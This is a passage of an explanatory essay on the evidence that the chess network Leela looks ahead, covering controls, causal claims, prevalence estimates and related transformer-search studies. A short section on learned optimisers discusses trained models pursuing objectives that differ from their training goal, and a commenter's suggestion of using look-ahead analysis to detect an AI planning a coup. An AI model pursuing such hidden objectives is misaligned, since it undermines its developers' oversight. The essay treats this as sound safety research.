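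In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), Méloux and colleagues review similar false positives in AI research. Several popular methods, including probes and some causal methods, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random parameters, which have learned nothing. They recommend running the same analysis on the trained network and on *B* random copies of it, then calculating

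*p* = (1 + *k*) / (*B* + 1)

where *k* is the number of random copies that score at least as high as the trained network. If none of 20 copies does, *p* is 1/21, or about 0.048, just below the conventional threshold of 0.05.

The researchers tried this on BERT, a language model, by training probes to tell whether a film review was positive or negative. Probes on every layer did much better than guessing, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those of probes on 100 random copies of BERT. A random network still passes on some information about which words a review contains, and a probe can learn from that.

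Other findings hold up under the comparison. In Pythia-160m, a small language model, a probe could predict a place's location from its name partly because the model's initial representations of the words already contained geographical information. But by the final layers, the probe did clearly better on the trained model than on copies in which the researchers had randomised everything after those initial representations.

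Leela's probe would probably pass this check easily, because it scored 77 percentage points higher on the trained network than on a random copy. A formal test would need more random copies, since *p* cannot fall below 1/2 with only one, but more copies are unlikely to close that gap.

Passing that test doesn't answer p.b.'s objection, though, because a network full of multi-move patterns is also a trained network. Méloux and colleagues list other comparisons, including partially trained versions of the same network. Comparing Leela with a version that had learned how the pieces move but couldn't yet solve these puzzles would be a much harder test. If a probe could predict the third move almost as well from that version, its accuracy would mostly reflect ordinary facts about the current position.

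Experiments that alter a network need random controls too. A large enough change to an activation in any direction might disrupt Leela's play, so researchers should compare changes in the direction they care about with changes of the same size in random directions. The ablations on Leela passed this kind of check, but subtracting the probe's direction did not. The causal evidence is therefore stronger for the squares and connections than for the representation that the probe reads.

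### Matching the claim to the evidence

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should match each claim to the kind of causal evidence behind it. They use a hierarchy from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, in which evidence at one level doesn't justify a claim at the next. For Leela, the levels look like this:

- **Association:** the activations predict the third move, as the probe shows.
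- **Intervention:** changing the activations changes the output, as patching and ablation show for puzzles like those tested.
- **Counterfactual:** in this puzzle, Leela would not have played the knight move if it had not foreseen the rook move. None of the experiments establishes this.

Removing one connection and rerunning the same puzzle shows what Leela does without any of the information that connection carries from h4. Some of that information may be unrelated to the rook move, so the result may differ from what Leela would do if it only failed to foresee that move.

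In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. Some papers described patching results with words like "encodes", or called a set of components "the" circuit when other circuits might produce the same behaviour. The researchers attribute this to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

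Even causal evidence can be consistent with several explanations. Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one magnetised and one not, which look and weigh the same. Only an interaction such as bringing a magnet near them reveals the difference. Look-ahead and multi-move patterns likewise give the same results in the experiments on Leela so far.

An example from Méloux and colleagues, adapted here to chess, shows how a different intervention can help. Suppose a network has two components, *A* and *B*, which each output 1 if a sacrifice works and 0 if it doesn't, and the network plays the sacrifice if either outputs 1. *A* might use a stored pattern while *B* looks ahead. If a researcher sets either component to 0, the network plays exactly as before, so the other component seems to explain everything.

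The researcher can learn more by setting a component to 1 in a position where the sacrifice fails. Setting *A* or *B* to 1 makes the network play the sacrifice anyway, so either one can determine the move. The equivalent experiment for Leela, which Jenner's team lacked, would insert a representation of a false future move and make Leela choose the move that prepares it. Even that result would not show whether Leela normally works out its future moves step by step.

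### Choosing positions on which the explanations disagree

To distinguish look-ahead from pattern recognition, researchers need positions where the two would lead to different moves. Repeating the original analyses on more puzzles isn't enough by itself. For instance, Sandmann and colleagues also applied them to puzzles in which Leela overrides the right solution, but a network could override either a stored pattern or a line it had calculated.

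The positions should be unfamiliar but easy for a network that looks ahead. The composed problems were unfamiliar but also very hard, so Leela's low estimates could mean either that it doesn't look ahead or that it couldn't look far enough. A short line with an unfamiliar block at the end would avoid this ambiguity.

Researchers would also have to know what was in the network's training data. According to p.b., clear proof that Leela lacks this kind of reasoning would require control over the training data in different training runs, or much more powerful interpretability methods. One could train several networks in the same way but omit different examples from each training set. The first set could leave out positions where a bishop blocks a rook's checkmate on the h-file, the second could leave out such blocks on every file, and the third could leave out positions where any piece blocks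 any checkmate. If the networks failed as soon as the exact pattern was missing, that would favour p.b.'s reading. If even the third network correctly rejected sacrifices that a block would refute, stored patterns would be a much less plausible explanation. Intermediate results would show roughly where such networks fall on Jenner's spectrum.

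## What follows from one sound case, and what does not

Suppose that further tests settle the dispute and Leela does look ahead. A counterexample refutes a universal negative claim about every kind of thing it belongs to. Leela is a chess network and a transformer, and its parameters come from gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters in training. So these claims would all be false:

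- No chess network learns look-ahead.
- No transformer learns look-ahead.
- Gradient descent never produces look-ahead.

"No language model learns look-ahead" could still be true, because Leela isn't a language model.

Any argument for a refuted claim must also fail. Suppose someone argues that a transformer has a fixed number of layers, that gradient descent finds only shallow patterns, and that trained transformers therefore never look ahead. If Leela looks ahead, either a premise is false or the conclusion doesn't follow. Leela does have a fixed number of layers, so the mistake must be elsewhere. Perhaps gradient descent finds more than shallow patterns, or perhaps enough shallow patterns amount to look-ahead. The counterexample doesn't show which, and it doesn't refute arguments for weaker conclusions, such as that look-ahead is rare.

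Finding look-ahead in one network doesn't show that most networks look ahead, or even that most chess networks do. Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a chess network similar to Leela in design and strength, and Jenner and colleagues say only that their own findings suggest it might use look-ahead or search.

### Who held the refuted claim

Refuting a universal claim is more useful if somebody believed it. François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, came close to making such a claim in a 2017 blog post, *The limitations of deep learning*. He wrote that deep learning models could not reason, plan for the long term or manipulate data as an algorithm does, "no matter how much data you throw at them". His reason was that a network is a chain of simple, continuous transformations of lists of numbers, and that most programs can't be written in this form.

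Leela is a chain of this kind, so if it looks ahead, such chains can look ahead. But this would be only limited evidence against Chollet's view, because a line of three moves is hardly long-term planning, and he said that most programs, not all, were beyond such networks. He also separated two reasons why a task might be out of reach. Either no network of practical size can do it, or one can but training can't produce it. If Leela looks ahead, neither reason applies to short look-ahead in chess.

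Chollet also wrote that nobody could train a model to read a description of a software product and generate the code, even with millions of examples. Language models now write working software from written descriptions. His claim was about behaviour, so people could refute it by running the models, without interpretability research. The models' success doesn't show how they write the code, since a model could in principle write programs by recombining stored patterns.

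A later edition of Chollet's *Deep Learning with Python* is milder in places. According to one heading in its chapter *The future of AI*, deep learning models "struggle to learn generalizable programs", and a single success doesn't refute a claim that models struggle. But the chapter also describes a trained model as a fitted curve that is "only capable of information storage", which is still a universal claim. Someone who believes it would probably describe Leela as p.b. does, as a large store of multi-move patterns. Look-ahead in Leela would refute this view, but the people who hold it are also the most likely to deny that Leela looks ahead.

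Other sceptics made weaker claims. The blog post *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* argues that a trained network has a fixed amount of computation for each input and that search is an inefficient way to use it. Its one-line summary is that gradient descent "won't select" for search, but the claim in the longer version is only that search is much less likely than people commonly believe, which a single case can't refute. The evidence from Leela is also mostly about following one line of play rather than about search.

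*Against Yudkowsky's evolution analogy for AI x-risk*, another blog post, shows how much the wording of a claim matters. Its author had argued that gradient descent would struggle to discover algorithms that improve a solution in repeated steps. The author then came across a paper in which a transformer seemed to have learned one, and at first thought this falsified the thesis, but later decided it didn't, because the network was a simplified one-layer transformer trained on very particular problems. The example refutes the claim that gradient descent can never find such an algorithm, but not the claim that "this is generally quite hard".

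### How the origin of a case limits its reach

Researchers can build a network with a chosen mechanism without training it. *Tracr* (2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program into the parameters of a transformer. *Transformers in the Dark* (2026) constructs transformers for several search algorithms and proves that they carry out the algorithms exactly, with a fixed number of layers. These constructions are existence proofs in the mathematical sense, and they refute the claim that no transformer can search.

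Showing that some parameters would make a transformer search doesn't refute the claim that no *trained* transformer searches, because gradient descent might never reach those parameters. *Transformers in the Dark* treats whether training finds them as a separate question, to be answered by experiment. *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (2025) warns against confusing what a transformer can express with what it can learn, and *From Expressivity to Sample Complexity* (2026) notes that much of the theory of expressivity is still largely detached from the question of learnability. *Tracr* also cautions that results in compiled models "do not necessarily generalise to real models".

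Researchers often show that gradient descent can find a mechanism by training a small network on a task designed for the purpose. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer with 6 layers and 1.2 million parameters to find paths through trees of 16 nodes. Each tree starts from a single root node, every node leads to at most two nodes below it, and a node that leads to none is called a leaf. The network received a list of the links, the root, and one leaf as the goal, and had to output the path from the root to the goal one node at a time. After training on 150,000 trees, it gave the whole path correctly for 99.7% of 15,000 new trees.

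The difficulty is at the top of the tree, where the network has to choose a branch before it is anywhere near the goal. Starting from the goal is easier, because every node has only one node directly above it. The network learned to work backwards. If the correct path is 1 → 4 → 7 → 9, the calculation for the first step goes roughly like this:

1. Layer 1 stores the upper node of each link together with the lower one. It also copies the goal, 9, to the place where the network will compute its next output.
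2. Layer 2 finds the link that ends in 9 and copies its upper node, 7.
3. Layer 3 finds the link that ends in 7 and copies 4.
4. Layer 4 finds the link that ends in 4 and copies 1. The network is already at 1, so the next node is 4.

With six layers, the network can climb five links this way. For longer paths, it also climbs from several other nodes at the same time, stores the partial paths at positions that hold no other useful information, such as commas, and joins the ones that overlap. For cases where this isn't enough, it has a heuristic of favouring a node with children over a leaf.

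This counts as look-ahead, since the network represents later steps and uses them to choose the next one. The evidence is also more precise than it is for Leela. To test the account, Brinkmann and colleagues replaced the output of an attention head with its output on a different tree that had the same node at the relevant distance above the goal. If that node is all the head contributes, the replacement should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five links, the network kept close to 100% of its performance. They also overwrote the stored partial paths. This made no difference when the goal was up to four links away and almost none at five, but it had a significant effect at greater distances, where the network should need those paths if the account is right.

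However, this network was trained on a single artificial task. Brinkmann and colleagues made the task easier to analyse by giving each node one token for the start of a link and another for the end, and they studied only inputs that listed the links from the leaves up to the root. They say it is unclear whether large language models would solve the task in a similar way, and that their findings don't support the claim that transformers have general reasoning abilities. But they expect the components they found to help researchers understand larger models.

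Some later work uses proofs about training instead of experiments. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) gives such a proof for paths in trees, and *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) gives one for depth-first search, which follows one route until it fails and then backs up to try another. In both, the transformer writes out its intermediate steps, so the proofs don't directly apply to a network like Leela that has to choose a move in one pass.

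Whether gradient descent finds a particular mechanism can depend on the training data. Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied the task of deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of links. They proved that a simplified transformer with *L* layers can solve this task whenever the shortest route between any two connected points has at most 3^*L* links, which is 9 links for two layers and 27 for three. Training led to the general algorithm when most of the examples were within this limit, and to a heuristic based on how many links each point has when most were beyond it. In experiments, standard transformers also learned the algorithm when the researchers kept the training examples within the limit.

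So the same architecture can provide an existence proof for an algorithm or for a heuristic, depending on its training examples. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (2024), small transformers trained on the right examples learned to search by a method that also joins partial paths. But they struggled with larger graphs, and neither making the models bigger nor letting them write out intermediate steps solved this.

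If Leela looks ahead, gradient descent can find look-ahead even when it is only one of many useful methods, which these small networks can't show. Jenner and colleagues point out that earlier studies used simple tasks that a network could solve with a single simple algorithm. Leela's developers wanted it to play strong chess, and look-ahead was at most a means to that. Chess rewards a huge number of heuristics besides look-ahead, and training could have produced a network that used only those heuristics.

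"In the wild" is a matter of degree. Leela's training targets came from a search program, and its developers also gave it some knowledge of how the pieces move. For each square, the network receives a list of the squares some piece could reach from there in one move. A network that had to learn the moves from games alone would be a stronger case.

Brinkmann and colleagues could describe their network's algorithm almost layer by layer, but Jenner and colleagues say that such a detailed account would be much harder to give for Leela, the more realistic network. The mechanism therefore tends to be least certain in the cases most relevant to real systems.

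### Why findings of heuristics elsewhere are compatible with Leela

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*. They examined how four language models (Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J) complete prompts like "226 − 68 =". The models use a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of rough rules that each belong to a single neuron, rather than subtracting column by column as a child would learn to. One neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions with a result between 150 and 180 and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to different patterns, such as an even first number. No single rule gives the answer, but their small effects add up to give 158 the highest score.

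In Llama3-8B, about 200 neurons in each of the middle and late layers, or 1.5% of the neurons there, were enough to account for most of the model's performance. The researchers could match 91% of these neurons to a recognisable heuristic. When they set all the neurons for one heuristic to zero, accuracy on the prompts it applied to fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other prompts fell less. The loss was only partial because each answer relies on several heuristics.

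The findings that at least one chess network looks ahead and that at least four language models do arithmetic with heuristics can both be true, because they are existence claims about different networks and tasks. A conflict arises only when someone turns one of them into a claim about all networks. The result for Leela, the chess network, would refute the claim that networks only ever learn heuristics, and the arithmetic result refutes the claim that "networks learn real algorithms" if that means they always do.

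Even within arithmetic, results differ between networks. Nikankin and colleagues cite studies in which small specialised networks learned a genuine algorithm for modular addition, the kind used on a clock face. They also say their own finding might not extend to language models that read numbers one digit at a time. The four models they studied read a number like 226 as a single token, whereas column subtraction works on separate digits.

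A single network can have both kinds of mechanism. The tree network of Brinkmann and colleagues does, and its heuristic matters mainly when the goal is too far away for the other method. So finding either a heuristic or look-ahead in Leela doesn't rule out the other.

### What Leela implies about language models and learned optimisers

Chess may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, and Jenner gives other reasons the result might not carry over to other systems in replies to comments on the team's blog post. Chess has exact states and moves, so researchers know what a representation of a future position should contain. He expects networks that deal with the real world to be much messier inside. A strong chess engine can also supply the right reason for a move, which tells researchers what future line to look for. With a language model, they might not have a single example where they are sure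 why it acted as it did.

Unlike Leela, language models can also write out several plans before choosing one. This might reduce their need to look ahead within the single pass that produces each token, so a language model that plans well in writing could still lack anything like Leela's mechanism. Only tests on language models themselves can determine whether they have one.

Much of the interest in learned search comes from concern about learned optimisers. In an interview on AXRP (2021), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger described a learned optimiser as a trained model that itself searches for a way to accomplish some objective. This objective may differ from the one the developers used in training. For example, developers might train a chess network to win, and the network might learn to search for moves that capture as many pieces as possible. The two goals usually favour similar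 moves, but they favour different ones when the winning move is a sacrifice.

A learned optimiser needs a search process and an objective that guides it. Leela is evidence for part of the search process, since following one line of play is a step towards search. Jenner writes that he never expected to find a compact, explicit objective. Any search in Leela would probably be specific to chess and full of chess heuristics. Redirecting that search would require what he calls a "goal slot", a place in the network where one could replace "checkmate the opponent" with, say, "lose the queen". The team didn't look for a goal slot, and Jenner doubts that Leela has one.

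So Leela would remove one reason for dismissing learned optimisers, the belief that networks can't learn to represent future steps and act on them. It gives no reason to think that a network has a goal of its own. Jenner and colleagues suggest that Leela might serve as a toy setting for studying the risks of learned optimisation.

Look-ahead could matter for safety even without an explicit goal. One commenter on the blog post suggested that if the method worked on more capable systems, researchers could identify the future actions that justify an AI's present ones and find out whether it was planning a coup. Jenner agreed that explicit goals might be less crucial than his post had implied. But he doubted that the current understanding of Leela was good enough for this, and his reasons for expecting other networks to be messier apply here too.

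### How much one result should change our beliefs

An existence proof can also change how likely we think the broader claims are, without proving any of them. We can calculate the change with Bayes' rule. We multiply each hypothesis's prior probability by the probability of the observed result if that hypothesis were true, then rescale the products so they add up to 1.

Here is an illustration with three hypotheses about look-ahead in trained networks, which start out equally likely. All the numbers are invented.

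| Hypothesis | Before | Probability of the Leela result | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead is common | 1/3 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.51 |
| It arises only where the task strongly rewards it | 1/3 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.46 |
| It never arises | 1/3 | 0.05 | 0.017 | 0.03 |

The products add up to 0.583, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. "Never" falls from 33% to 3%. The other two hypotheses are still close together, because chess strongly rewards look-ahead, so both predict that Leela would have it. The result favours "common" over "only where strongly rewarded" by a factor of only 0.9 / 0.8 = 1.125.

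The third hypothesis keeps a small probability because the researchers might have misinterpreted their measurements. The 0.05 is the chance of getting results like theirs from a network that doesn't look ahead. Someone who finds p.b.'s objection convincing would choose a much higher number, such as 0.3. The final probabilities would then be 0.45, 0.40 and 0.15, so "never" would still be plausible. This is why the interpretation of the Leela experiments matters much more than the sample size.

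A test on a task that gives little reward for look-ahead would separate the first two hypotheses much better than a test on a second strong chess network. Suppose the test would find look-ahead with probability 0.7 if it is common, 0.1 if it arises only where the task strongly rewards it, and 0.05 if it never arises. Starting from the probabilities in the table, and assuming that the two studies don't share a mistake, a positive result would move them to 0.88, 0.11 and less than 0.01. A negative result would move them to 0.26, 0.69 and 0.05.

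### Favourable cases and unpublished failures

Jenner's account of how the project began shows that chess was a deliberate choice. He had heard that the language model gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct was surprisingly good at chess, and thought it might need some internal search to play that well. He then learned that Leela's network was much stronger. He writes that he felt "pretty convinced" that any network this strong had to do something search-like, and that chess was a case where learned search "seems relatively favored".

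Studying a task where look-ahead is most likely makes sense if the aim is to find out whether it ever arises. But the same choice makes the result weak evidence of how common look-ahead is, for the reason the table shows. More cases of the same kind don't help much. There are also reports of planning in networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes into place, but thinking ahead helps in that task too.

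A further problem arises if researchers publish only their successes. Suppose that ten teams each study a different network, all on tasks that strongly reward look-ahead, and that a team publishes only if it finds look-ahead. Suppose also that the probabilities in the table apply to each team separately, and that a reader learns only that at least one team has succeeded. If *p* is the probability that a single team succeeds, the probability of at least one success is

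1 − (1 − *p*)^10

For the first two hypotheses, this probability is almost exactly 1. For "never" it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 0.40, because ten teams have ten chances to misinterpret their results. Starting again from equal probabilities, the reader ends up with about 0.42 for each of the first two hypotheses and 0.17 for "never". The result no longer favours "common" over "only where strongly rewarded", and "never" is almost six times as likely as it was in the table.

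The extra probability for "never" comes entirely from the chance that the one published case is a false positive. If that case is sound, it refutes "never" however many failures went unpublished. So a reader who worries about unpublished failures should examine the published case more closely and be especially reluctant to infer from it how common look-ahead is.

Nobody knows how many people have looked for look-ahead in another network, found nothing clear and not published. There is no particular evidence that unpublished failures lie behind the Leela result, and researchers do publish unfavourable findings in this area. Nikankin and colleagues reported heuristics where they might have found an algorithm, and p.b. published evidence against search in Leela. Readers could correct for unpublished failures if teams reported every network they examined, including those that gave no result.

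## Measuring how often the network uses the mechanism

Even a complete list of the networks that teams had examined wouldn't show how often any one of them looks ahead. The existence claim would be true whether Leela looks ahead in nearly every position or only when a sacrifice is available. A claim about how often it does so is a prevalence claim about inputs, and most people who ask probably mean the positions that come up in ordinary games.

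### Why the puzzle set gives no frequency

Jenner and colleagues kept the 22,500 of 900,000 puzzles (2.5%) that met their criteria. The share of ordinary positions in which Leela looks ahead could be higher or lower than 2.5%.

The true share could be higher because each criterion may have excluded positions in which Leela looks ahead. Leela may look ahead even where the weak network also finds the move. When the opponent has two good replies, look-ahead is harder to detect but no less likely. The requirement that Leela solve the puzzle also excluded relevant cases. Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 puzzles that met similar criteria, except that Leela gets them wrong even though an earlier layer favours the right move. The original analyses gave similar results on these puzzles, with somewhat smaller effects. The failed puzzles make up 27% of the total when added to their 23,601 solved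 puzzles.

The share could also be lower, because even the original 900,000 puzzles are unusual positions. Lichess generates them automatically, using heuristics and computer analysis to find interesting moments in human games. If 5% of ordinary positions would qualify as puzzles, and Leela looks ahead only in those that would also pass the filter, then it looks ahead in 2.5% of that 5%, or about one position in 800. The 5% is invented, but the puzzle data don't rule out a figure this low.

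The filter also raised the share of puzzles in which the first two moves land on the same square, mostly sacrifices, from 47% to 83%. In an appendix, Jenner and colleagues report results separately for these puzzles and the rest, mostly as plots. The colour scale for the average effect of patching each attention head is marked up to 0.4 for puzzles where the squares match and up to 0.15 where they differ. They also checked whether L12H12, the head that carries information from the third move's square to the first move's, sends it to the square of the opponent's move instead when the first two squares differ. Cutting that connection had even less effect than cutting the one to the first move's square.

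We can partly correct for the changed mix by reweighting the groups. Suppose patching the third move's square had an average effect of 0.8 where the squares differ (an invented figure). The published average of 1.88 would then require an average effect of (1.88 − 0.17 × 0.8) / 0.83 ≈ 2.10 in the other group. With the original proportions, the overall average would be 0.47 × 2.10 + 0.53 × 0.8 ≈ 1.41. This restores only the proportion of sacrifices. We can't estimate the effect in the easy positions that the researchers discarded, because nobody measured it there.

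### Why an average effect is not a frequency

Even within the filtered puzzles, the average of 1.88 doesn't tell us how many of them involve look-ahead. Suppose that patching reduces the log odds of the best move by 6 in 30% of positions and by 0.1 in the rest. The average is

0.3 × 6 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 1.87

A reduction of 1.87 in every position would give the same average, but it would mean that the third move's square always matters, rather than hardly mattering in most positions.

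The published margin of error, ±0.04, shows that the real effects vary widely from puzzle to puzzle. It is twice the standard error, which is the standard deviation of the effects (a measure of their spread) divided by the square root of the number of puzzles. The standard deviation is therefore about 0.02 × √22,500 = 3, larger than the average effect. In the invented 30% example it is 2.7, so the real results look more like that example than like a uniform effect.

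The average and the spread together don't determine the share. Reductions of 7.1 in 25% of puzzles and 0.15 in the rest would fit both figures, and so would reductions of 9.0 in 15% of puzzles and 0.6 in the rest. Researchers have to look at the puzzles individually to find the share.

Jenner and colleagues report some results as shares of puzzles, but none of these is the share in which Leela looks ahead. The figure of just over 10% for removing one connection in L12H12 may underestimate that share, since other heads could carry the same information. The piece heads also do simpler work, so their 60% figure may be an overestimate.

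### How look-ahead varies with the type of position

*Understanding the Learned Look-Ahead Behavior of Chess Neural Networks*, by Diogo Cruz, gives the most detailed account of where the mechanism appears. Cruz used the same modified version of Leela and the same three methods, but sorted the puzzles by the squares where the pieces land. Each new landing square gets the next number, starting from 1, so the running example, with its moves to g6, g6 and h4, has the code 112.

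Sorting the puzzles this way revealed large differences:

| Code | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's square | Heads that matter most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 112 | The opponent replies on the first move's square, and the third move lands elsewhere | Strongest | L12H12 |
| 123 | All three moves land on different squares | Weaker | None stands out |
| 122 | The third move lands on the square of the opponent's reply | Weakest | None stands out |
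| 111 | All three moves land on the same square | Not separable from the first move's | Two heads in layer 11 |

L12H12 also does more to carry information back from future moves when the line ends in checkmate, while L12H17, another head in the same layer, is more active in longer lines that don't.

Cruz also looked at longer lines. In five-move puzzles, the effect of the fifth move's square depends on the last three landing squares in the same way that the third move's does in shorter puzzles. The effect is strong for 11223, moderate for 11234 and barely visible for 11233. This suggests that Leela handles moves at different distances with similar machinery, instead of learning each distance separately. But L12H12 doesn't behave as expected for the codes 12334 and 12344, and for the seventh move the strong and moderate cases are about equal.

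The evidence for look-ahead to the seventh move, which is the solver's fourth, comes from about 2,200 puzzles. Seven-move puzzles are scarce, so Cruz relaxed the filter: he let the weak network give the first move a probability of up to 20% and dropped the condition on the opponent's reply. Probes were less accurate for moves further ahead, and for the seventh move they did only slightly better than probes on a random network. Patching the seventh move's square had a small but measurable effect for most codes. Cruz concludes that the seventh move is probably near the limit of what Leela can represent. "Up to seven moves ahead" is therefore the furthest look-ahead for which there is any evidence, and it doesn't measure how far Leela usually looks.

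### More than one line of play

To test whether Leela considers more than one line, Cruz selected puzzles in which it gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30%. Each first move began a three-move line, and Leela had to give every later move in both lines a probability of at least 70%. One of the lines had to be the puzzle's solution. Cruz also excluded checkmates and required the first and third moves of both lines to land on four different squares. Of 4,062,423 Lichess puzzles, 609 met these criteria.

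With the lines labelled A and B, patching the square of B's third move often made Leela more likely to play A's first move, and patching the square of A's third move often had the reverse effect. One would expect this if Leela uses the third move of each line to judge the first. L12H12 seemed to carry information back along each line separately.

A simpler explanation for why A gains when B loses is that Leela's move probabilities have to add up to 1, and in these positions the two moves share most of the total. Anything that lowers B's probability therefore tends to raise A's. The experiment is good evidence that information about both lines affects the output, but it doesn't show that Leela compares the lines in any way beyond scoring each move and converting the scores to probabilities.

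The samples are also small, with 36, 111, 49 and 71 puzzles in the four groups for which Cruz shows patching results. Because Cruz selected positions in which Leela did not clearly favor one of two moves, the results don't show how often it considers two lines when one move is clearly better.

Cruz acknowledges other limits: the methods can miss effects that many parts of the network share, some codes had too few puzzles to analyse, and the study can't determine whether Leela is planning or doing sophisticated pattern matching. The dispute over what to call the mechanism therefore also applies to the longer lines. Cruz reuses the original set of about 22,000 puzzles but gives its thresholds as 5% for the weak network's probability of the first move and 70% for the opponent's reply, while Jenner and colleagues give 10% and 50%. The discrepancy hardly affects a comparison between codes, but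 it would affect any claim about what share of puzzles qualify.

No single figure for how often Leela uses look-ahead will apply to all kinds of chess positions. If look-ahead is much more common in positions with code 112, a sample full of sacrifices will give a much higher figure than a sample of quiet positions. A test that relies on L12H12 will also miss positions in which Leela uses other heads to look ahead.

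### Estimating the frequency properly

Measuring how often Leela uses look-ahead first requires an unfiltered sample of positions. Researchers could easily draw positions at random from a large collection of games, taking one from each game because neighbouring positions are so similar. Sandmann and colleagues have already run Leela on 10,000 positions from a public collection of games between chess programs to study how its preferred moves change from layer to layer, but they didn't measure how often it used look-ahead in that sample.

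Next, the researchers need a yes-or-no criterion to apply to each position, which they should choose before seeing the results. For example, they could count a position as "yes" if patching the third move's square reduces the log odds of Leela's chosen move by at least 1.5 and by more than patching any unrelated square does.

This is harder to apply outside puzzles, because patching requires a known third move and an ordinary position often has several good continuations. The researchers could use the line Leela rates most likely, but sometimes several lines will be about equally likely. They also need an altered position that changes Leela's move without changing the weak network's assessment much, and there may be no such position when the best move is obvious. They should report untestable positions separately instead of counting them as "no". If 20% of positions were untestable and Leela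 looked ahead in 45% of the rest, the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 36% to 56%.

The last step is to correct for the test's mistakes. Let *p* be the true share of positions in which Leela looks ahead. The test has a detection rate *s*, the probability of a "yes" when Leela does look ahead, and a false-alarm rate *f*, the probability of a "yes" when it doesn't. The observed share of "yes" results, *q*, is a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

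*q* = *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

Suppose the test says "yes" in 30% of positions, detects 60% of real cases and has a false-alarm rate of 5%. Then

*p* = (0.30 − 0.05) / (0.60 − 0.05) = 0.25 / 0.55 ≈ 0.45

We can check this with 1,000 positions. Leela looks ahead in about 455 of them, and the test detects 273 of those. It also gives 27 false positives among the other 545, for a total of 300 positive results, as observed. The true share is about 1.5 times the observed share because the test misses many more real cases than it falsely reports.

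The answer depends heavily on the error rates. In every row of this table the test says "yes" in 30% of positions:

| Detection rate *s* | False-alarm rate *f* | Estimated share *p* |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.29 |
| 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.71 |
| 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.00 |

In the last row, false alarms alone would account for every positive result. Sampling error matters less. With 1,000 positions and known error rates, the 95% margin on the estimate of 0.45 is about ±0.05. A larger sample would shrink that margin but would not correct a wrong value for *s*.

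The error rates must also come from positions similar to those in the sample. If researchers measured the detection rate on sacrifices, where the effects are strongest, it would probably be too high for other positions, and the formula would underestimate look-ahead there. They could avoid this by estimating look-ahead separately for each of Cruz's codes and weighting the results by how common each code is in ordinary games.

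### Why the error rates are hard to find

Doctors can measure the error rates of a quick test by comparing its results with those of a better test. Nobody can do this for a test of whether Leela looks ahead, because there is no better test and no set of positions in which anyone knows the answer for certain.

Running the test on a partly trained Leela that can't yet solve tactical puzzles might roughly estimate the false-alarm rate. For a rough detection rate, researchers could adapt the test to a network whose look-ahead they already understand, such as the small path-finding network of Brinkmann and colleagues. But that network is so different from Leela that its detection rate would be a guess when applied to chess. Reporting the estimate of how often Leela uses look-ahead for a range of plausible error rates would be more honest than choosing one pair.

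The objection that Leela only recognises multi-move patterns raises a more serious problem. If p.b. is right that such patterns would produce the same measurements, the test is as likely to give a "yes" when Leela merely recognises a pattern as when it looks ahead. Then *s* equals *f*, the formula divides by zero, and the test gives no information about look-ahead in the strict sense. Researchers could still estimate how often Leela's move depends on information about a specific future move, a weaker property that the experiments can detect.

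There doesn't seem to be a published estimate of either frequency for ordinary play. Sandmann and colleagues come closest to a yes-or-no criterion when, for one analysis, they select the puzzles in which patching shows that look-ahead is present. Those puzzles had already passed a filter much like the original one, so even a full count of them would cover only difficult tactical puzzles.

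## Testing whether the mechanism is reliable and decides the output

Even a good estimate of how often Leela looks ahead would not show how often look-ahead determines its move. Researchers have found positions where Leela's look-ahead seems to work but something else in the network determines the move. They have also found that planning in a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban breaks down on unfamiliar levels.

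### Reading Leela's preferred move at every layer

Leela normally converts only its last layer's activations into move probabilities. Sandmann and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to apply the same conversion to each earlier layer's activations, which showed the move Leela would play if it stopped at that layer. Because Leela rescales its activations after every layer, the researchers set the contributions of all later layers to zero but kept the rescaling.

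To check whether these early readings were meaningful, the researchers had the layers play chess against each other. On the Elo scale, the usual measure of chess strength, the first layer's moves rated about 610, the sixth layer's 990, the twelfth's 1,120, the fourteenth's 1,670 and the complete network's 2,270. The moves improve with depth, and most of the gain comes in the last three layers.

Leela's top-ranked move can change several times across the layers, rather than the layers gradually narrowing down to an answer. In one puzzle that Leela solves with a knight sacrifice, the sacrifice first ranks top after the seventh layer. A queen check that loses the queen for nothing then overtakes it. The sacrifice regains the lead, loses it to a rook move, and finishes on top with a probability of 88%.

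### Puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong

Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzles" for positions where the right move ranks first at an earlier layer but isn't the final choice. In one of them, Black can sacrifice the queen and give checkmate on the next move. The sacrifice ranks first at each of the six layers before the last, and its probability reaches 57%. In the last layer it drops to 35.99%, and a pawn move that leaves Black hopelessly lost overtakes it with 36.12%.

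The researchers' set of 8,648 forgotten puzzles includes only those where Leela gives each of the solver's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier moves have been played. Leela can therefore finish these lines after someone else has started them.

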